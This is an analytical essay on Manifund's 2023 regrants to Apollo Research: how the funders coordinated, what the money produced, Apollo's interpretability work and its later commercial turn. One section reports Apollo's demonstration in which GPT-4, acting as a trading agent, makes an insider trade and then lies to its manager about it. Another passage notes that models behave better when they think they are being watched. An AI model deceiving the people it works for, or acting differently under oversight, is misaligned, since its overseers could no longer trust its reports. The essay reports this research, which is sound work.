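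Apollo's request to fund three particular posts also matters less than it seems. Bergal and colleagues report that Caleb Parikh, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, described the general problem when he assessed a workshop run by Conjecture. An organisation with flexible funding has an incentive to show donors its most attractive project. If they pay for it, the organisation can move the money it would have spent there to something less valuable. Partly for this reason, Parikh treated the workshop grant as only about a quarter as cost-effective as it would otherwise have been. The discount for Apollo should be much smaller, because it would probably have spent any freed-up money on more researchers. But a regrantor still had to ask what Apollo would do with an extra $300,000, whichever posts the application named.

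### Who decides how much is enough

Apollo said that its popularity had made fundraising harder. Several funders had assumed that someone else had already filled its funding gap, or had wanted to give less because they expected others to give more. Chen's first argument was an example of this. The reasoning is sensible for each funder, but if they all wait for one another, a popular project can stay short of money.

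Abramovitch was puzzled that SFF and Open Philanthropy did not pay for everything, but he also worried that Apollo might raise too much. He thought the funders had no good way of agreeing on how much Apollo should receive in total. Apollo naturally wanted to raise as much as it could, and he didn't think this was best for the field, partly because Apollo spent a lot of time fundraising as a result. He suspected there was an amount Apollo should not exceed in its first year, though he didn't know what it was.

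Apollo replied that its spending target was "not infinite" and that it was asking for more because it had obvious uses for the money, mainly hiring. This doesn't solve Abramovitch's problem, since the only upper limit was Apollo's own estimate of $5–7 million.

Lightspeed and SFF coordinated their grants because they had similar applicants and the same largest funder, Jaan Tallinn. Lightspeed settled its amounts first. SFF's recommenders and funders then took the Lightspeed money into account when they chose a total for each applicant, to avoid giving too much to groups that had applied to both. A grant from one source could therefore reduce the grant from another. SFF did not mention Manifund in its explanation. If its recommenders knew about the regrants and adjusted for them, part of the $310,249 saved Tallinn money and added nothing to Apollo's budget.

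Abramovitch was later stricter with Timaeus, another research group he had supported through Manifund. When he heard that it had received about $500,000 from SFF, he ruled out further regrants to it for the time being. Apollo had four times that amount when he funded it, although his contribution was small.

Manifund's guidance has also moved towards Chen's position. In 2025 Manifund wrote that its donors were not keen to replace Open Philanthropy's money, and that the large funders should already know of any organisation that had raised more than $1 million. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review for Manifund, Richardson (2025) applied similar reasoning to a $200,000 regrant to the research group Epoch AI. He counted Epoch's earlier support from Open Philanthropy and SFF against the grant, and said he would have been happier with such a large sum if several regrantors had shared it.

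Richardson did not discuss Apollo. It would have done better on the second point, since three regrantors backed it and it was only about two months old, so the funding was hardly a routine top-up for an established organisation. It would have done less well on the first, because it had already passed the $1 million mark. In its 2026 review, Manifund called the grant less exciting than some of its others because Open Philanthropy and SFF had funded Apollo first, with $2 million.

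## What the money did and how the grant has been judged

Apollo reported on the grant in two comments of two sentences each. In mid-2024 it wrote on its Manifund page that its first-year review included "the projects we used the Manifund funding for". Around the start of 2026 it closed the project "after forgetting about it for a long time" and linked to its *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024), by then about a year old. Manifund asks grantees who close a project to describe the results and any major changes from the proposal. There had been major changes, but Apollo did not describe them.

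The review, *The First Year of Apollo Research* (Apollo Research, 2024), counts seven sources of philanthropic money and two commercial contracts, but does not name the philanthropic funders or link any project to them. Readers can learn what Apollo did in its first year, but not what Manifund's regrants paid for. Apollo may not have known either, since it had no obvious reason to track the regrants separately.

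### Staff and deadlines

Apollo grew from seven to 15 full-time equivalents in about eight months. If that period ended when the review came out, around Apollo's first anniversary on 29 May 2024, new staff began arriving around the end of September 2023, as Apollo had said they would in its application. Fifteen was the bottom of its forecast of 15 to 30 people. Apollo partly blamed funding, saying it could not make firm offers quickly enough and some good candidates took industry jobs instead.

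Eight more people at $200,000 each cost $1.6 million a year, and the first $310,249 from Manifund would have paid about a fifth of that. The eight presumably include the three positions in the application.

Apollo did less well on its research deadlines. It published most of the conceptual texts it had promised during the year, including the auditing framework and the theory of change. But it had also promised results from both its interpretability and evaluations work by the end of September, and its first prominent evaluation result came at the start of November. The interpretability team shared nothing from its own agenda for six months, because Apollo feared that publishing might speed up AI progress. The closest thing to an interpretability result in September was a paper on sparse autoencoders by outside scholars whom Sharkey had supervised. Apollo later wrote that the lack of outside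 feedback had done more harm than it expected, and that it was unsure whether the secrecy had been right.

### A trading bot and a better autoencoder

Apollo showed a video of the November result at the UK's AI Safety Summit. Hogg (2023) describes the video in *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users*. Apollo's researchers set up GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as "Alpha", a trading system at an invented company. A user told Alpha that the company was in trouble, then passed on news of a surprise merger and warned that management would not want Alpha to trade on the tip. GPT-4 at first declined because of the risk. The user then wrote that the announcement was hours away, that a downturn could finish the company and that everyone was counting on Alpha. GPT-4 made the trade. It told its manager, "Amy", that it had relied on market information and internal discussion,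 and it lied again when she asked directly.

This was an early concrete example of a model deceiving the person it worked for without being told to. The video shows one staged conversation under heavy pressure, so it cannot show how often a model would behave this way. The deception was also easy to detect, because GPT-4 wrote out its reasons, including the need for plausible deniability, where the researchers could read them. The application had raised the concern that a model might also hide its aims from its testers.

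The interpretability result was a different way to train sparse autoencoders, which Braun, Taylor and colleagues proposed in May 2024 in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. An ordinary autoencoder only has to reproduce a layer's activity, so it can use much of its dictionary for patterns in the data that have little effect on what the network does.

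The end-to-end method changes what the autoencoder must get right. The researchers replace a layer's real activity with the autoencoder's version, run the rest of the network as usual and compare the final outputs. With the network itself frozen, they train the autoencoder to minimise

KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖Enc(a)‖₁

The first term measures how far the altered network's output probabilities, ŷ, are from the original ones, y. The second penalises the autoencoder's active features, Enc(a), with strength φ. A third version also penalises differences in the layers after the replaced one.

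Braun and colleagues tested all three on GPT2-small, a small language model from 2019. Each autoencoder started with 46,080 possible features. At one middle layer, they compared three that damaged the model's predictions by similar amounts:

| Training method | Features active at a time | Features in use overall | Increase in prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
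| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The new methods needed roughly half as many active features, or fewer, to explain the same behaviour. But the plain end-to-end version had a serious flaw, because the network often reached the right output by a different internal route, and training again from a different random start produced quite different features. Someone using it to explain the original network might have explained another computation. The third version needs more active features than the second, but it is more useful because it largely fixed this problem. In an automated test, its features were at least as easy to interpret as the ordinary ones. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

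This was a solid improvement to a tool many researchers used, but it was still far from auditing an advanced model for deception, since the experiments covered only GPT2-small and an even smaller model trained on children's stories.

Neither result can be credited to the regrants alone. Apollo presented the trading demonstration only weeks after the earliest date it expected new staff, so the existing team must have done much of the work. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, supplied much of the computing power for the autoencoder paper. Sharkey had the idea for the paper and Braun led the analysis, and both were at Apollo from the start. Jordan Taylor came from the MATS mentoring programme and the University of Queensland. The fourth author, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, was at Apollo but not on its launch list, so he may have held one of the posts that donors on Manifund helped to fund.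 But Open Philanthropy and Tallinn had put far more into the same budget.

### What became of the interpretability arm

The most ambitious interpretability project in the first-year review produced mostly negative results. Apollo had tried to build a framework from scratch in about nine months, along with a method called the Local Interaction Basis, which rewrites a network's activity in terms of features that matter to its computation and interact with few others. Apollo admitted that it had moved to large models before it was sure about toy ones.

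This appears to be the "new agenda" in the Manifund application, where Apollo called its early results promising and asked for staff to try the method on larger models. If so, the regrants helped pay for a step that Apollo later considered premature. That does not make the grant a mistake, because speculative research often fails, and Apollo published the failure. But Apollo had presented staff as the main constraint in the application, and on this project more staff could not have made up for weak evidence from small models.

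Apollo then tried to decompose a network's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, instead of its activity. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) described encouraging results on toy models. Apollo was also testing whether simple probes of a model's internals could detect deception, and found them useful as one safeguard among several but not reliable enough alone. It still hoped to become a major centre for interpretability outside the big companies and was looking for a large funder to support this.

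Sharkey left within months, and by June 2025 his profile on GreaterWrong's *Lee Sharkey* listed him at Goodfire, an interpretability company. His team there has continued the work on parameters, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*. Another of Apollo's interpretability researchers moved to the safety organisation FAR.AI and then to Google DeepMind, according to FAR.AI's *Stefan Heimersheim*. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* described teams for scheming, monitoring and governance but none for interpretability.

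So the people and some of the ideas stayed in the field, but Apollo lost half of the plan that the regrantors had funded, and with it the combination of two arms that Hubinger had most liked. The reason for combining them has also become more pressing. Apollo now reports that advanced models sometimes reason at length about whether someone is overseeing them, and that they appear better aligned when they do, which is close to what it warned about in 2023.

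### Apollo in 2026

Apollo now has around forty people, according to Manifund (2026). It opened an office in San Francisco and planned another in Washington for June. Apollo used to study mainly whether today's models scheme, meaning that they covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend. It now studies mainly how scheming might arise as training changes. It also sells Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents and can block their actions.

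The change of legal form took about two and a half years instead of one. Apollo Research said when it announced its conversion to a public benefit corporation that the new company had bought intellectual property from the non-profit at a price set by an outside valuer. The non-profit is to spend its remaining money on its original mission. The 2023 donors' charitable gifts helped produce research that a company may now use commercially. The charity got something in return, but Apollo did not publish the price. Apollo also reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of its funders and may put the mission ahead of other interests. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its advisers since 2024, was the first to hold the seat.

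### How the 2023 predictions turned out

Hubinger's fear about access to the best models came true only briefly. In its first year Apollo tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service before release, and in late 2024 it tested OpenAI's o1 model before the public could use it. *About Apollo* says the organization ran evaluations for all the major labs in 2025. In November 2026 Apollo reported on a pilot with deeper access, in which six evaluators spent four months examining OpenAI's training, evaluations and internal use of models. Hubinger had also worried that Apollo would draw people away from safety jobs at the big labs, but the first-year review describes candidates choosing industry because Apollo could not pay enough or decide fast enough.

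Part of this access now comes with commercial contracts. Apollo wrote at its launch that selling audits might create bad incentives, and by 2024 its paying customers included frontier AI companies. Hubinger's doubt about whether the labs would cooperate has largely gone, but how free Apollo is to criticise them matters more than in 2023.

The fear that Apollo would hire too fast also looks mostly wrong. Apollo reported that new employees could contribute to core projects within a week or two, and that its spending stayed within 2% of budget for two quarters. It then slowed its hiring, adding five people in the second half of 2024. All of this is Apollo's own account, but in the same review Apollo admitted other mistakes, such as projects that were too large and a lack of official advisers, so it probably would have mentioned a failed expansion.

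Abramovitch was right that fundraising would take up too much of Apollo's time. The leadership complained about it after one year and again after 18 months. He did not get the non-profit he wanted. He also guessed that Apollo might be able to spend more than $20 million a year within four years, a period that runs until mid-2027. Forty people at the 2023 rate of $200,000 each would cost $8 million a year, though the cost per person has probably risen.

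Abramovitch's prediction that Apollo would beat most grants per dollar after 18 to 24 months is harder to judge, because nobody carried out the review he had in mind. Richardson looked back at Manifund's grants around that time and chose three favourites and three poor fits, but Apollo was in neither group. The following year Manifund asked Claude to rank all its regrants and published six of the top eight as its "top hits", with Apollo last on the list. If that ranking is sound, Abramovitch's grant did better than the typical regrant. But his prediction was about results per dollar, and some of the other grants were very small. One paid the philosopher Rob Long $7,200 to study AI consciousness for five weeks. He went on to found Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million.

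### The tenfold return

Manifund also guessed that Apollo had raised about $20 million in its 2026 seed round (a young company's first substantial sale of shares) and estimated that the regrants had returned about ten times their value.

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) explains the method as applied to another grantee, Timaeus. It treats donors as investors buying shares in an organisation's future good effects, or "impact equity". If donors give a total of R₁ in the first year and receive a fraction *s* of this equity, the whole organisation is worth R₁/*s*. If later funders pay R₂ for the same fraction, it is worth R₂/*s*, so its value has grown by a factor of R₂/R₁. Nobody knows *s*, but it cancels out if it stays the same from year to year. Manifund states that it assumes this, and that it counts all the donations in one year as a single round.

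Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023 and later merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credited Timaeus with a fifth of that, or $32 million, for a 53-fold return. Manifund did not publish the same calculation for Apollo, but the tenfold figure probably comes from dividing $20 million by the $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF, which gives exactly ten.

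That divisor is too small. Apollo's known funding for 2023, including the regrants, was $2.74–2.94 million, which reduces the return to about sevenfold. Manifund's formula also ignores dilution, which shrinks earlier investors' share of a company when it sells new shares. If Apollo had sold a fifth of its impact equity in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the first donors would have kept about half of their original share (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), and the return would have fallen to three- or fourfold.

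The $20 million is itself a guess, because Apollo did not disclose how much it raised. It named the investors, led by the venture firm 50Y, and said the round was oversubscribed. The return is proportional to the size of the round, so a $10 million round would halve every figure above.

Money raised later is a poor measure of impact in this case, so better data would not fix the estimate. Apollo raised the seed round to build products, and its investors bought a claim on future profits. Donors in 2023 paid for about a year of research and got no such claim, so there is little reason to think that the two groups bought the same fraction of the organisation. The comparison makes more sense for Timaeus, whose later money also came from a philanthropic funder. Even there, a large grant reflects what the funder expects the organisation to achieve, which may differ from what it has achieved.

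The seed round shows that people with their own money at stake thought Apollo was competent, and Apollo could hardly have raised it without the reputation it built in its first years. But the method assigns every dollar from 2023 the same return, whether it arrived first or would have come from someone else anyway. It therefore can't account for Manifund's stated reason for finding this grant less exciting, which was that about $2 million had already come in. Manifund was also raising money for its next round of regranting when it published these figures, and it had picked its successes in hindsight.

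Manifund has judged the regrantors more favourably than the grant. In a follow-up list of people it would like to fund, Manifund (2026) cites early support for Apollo as a sign of Hubinger's and Abramovitch's good judgement. Hume, who gave more than both of them together, appears only as "an early regrantor". The judgements of the regrantors and the grant can reasonably differ, since a regrantor can recognise a good organisation early without giving it money it would otherwise have lacked.

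### Manifund's later standards

In its guidance for the next group of regrantors, Manifund (2025) recommends grants that are "local, small & fast", typically of $5,000 to $50,000. Local means that the regrantor finds the project through personal contacts before the large funders know about it. The Apollo grant was only partly local. Hubinger knew Hobbhahn from MATS, and Manifund uses Hubinger's mentees as an example of the people it would most like him to support. But Open Philanthropy had already funded Apollo, which was also past the $1 million mark. Manifund also leaves an organisation's yearly planning to Open Philanthropy and SFF, whereas Apollo had asked for a year of salaries.

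Hume and Hubinger could not have followed this advice because Manifund had not yet written it, and Manifund does not treat it as a strict rule. Chen had argued in 2023 for leaving larger grants to others. In a note added to Richardson's review, he recalled a "regrantor game of chicken" over Apollo and Timaeus, in which everyone thought both were obviously good but it was unclear who should spend their budget on them. He now thought funders should act more like early investors and be glad of the chance to fund such groups. His criticism of waiting is fair, but it applies better to Timaeus, which had no other research funding at the time.

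Hobbhahn's own grants are much closer to the 2025 guidance than the one Apollo received. Manifund gave him $100,000 to distribute that year, and his Manifund profile lists ten gifts totaling $87,500, most of them $10,000 or less. He warned applicants that he would spend less than five minutes on each. The largest gift, $25,000, went to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs a conference venue in Berkeley. He wrote that the venue was worth supporting but should get its money from institutional donors.
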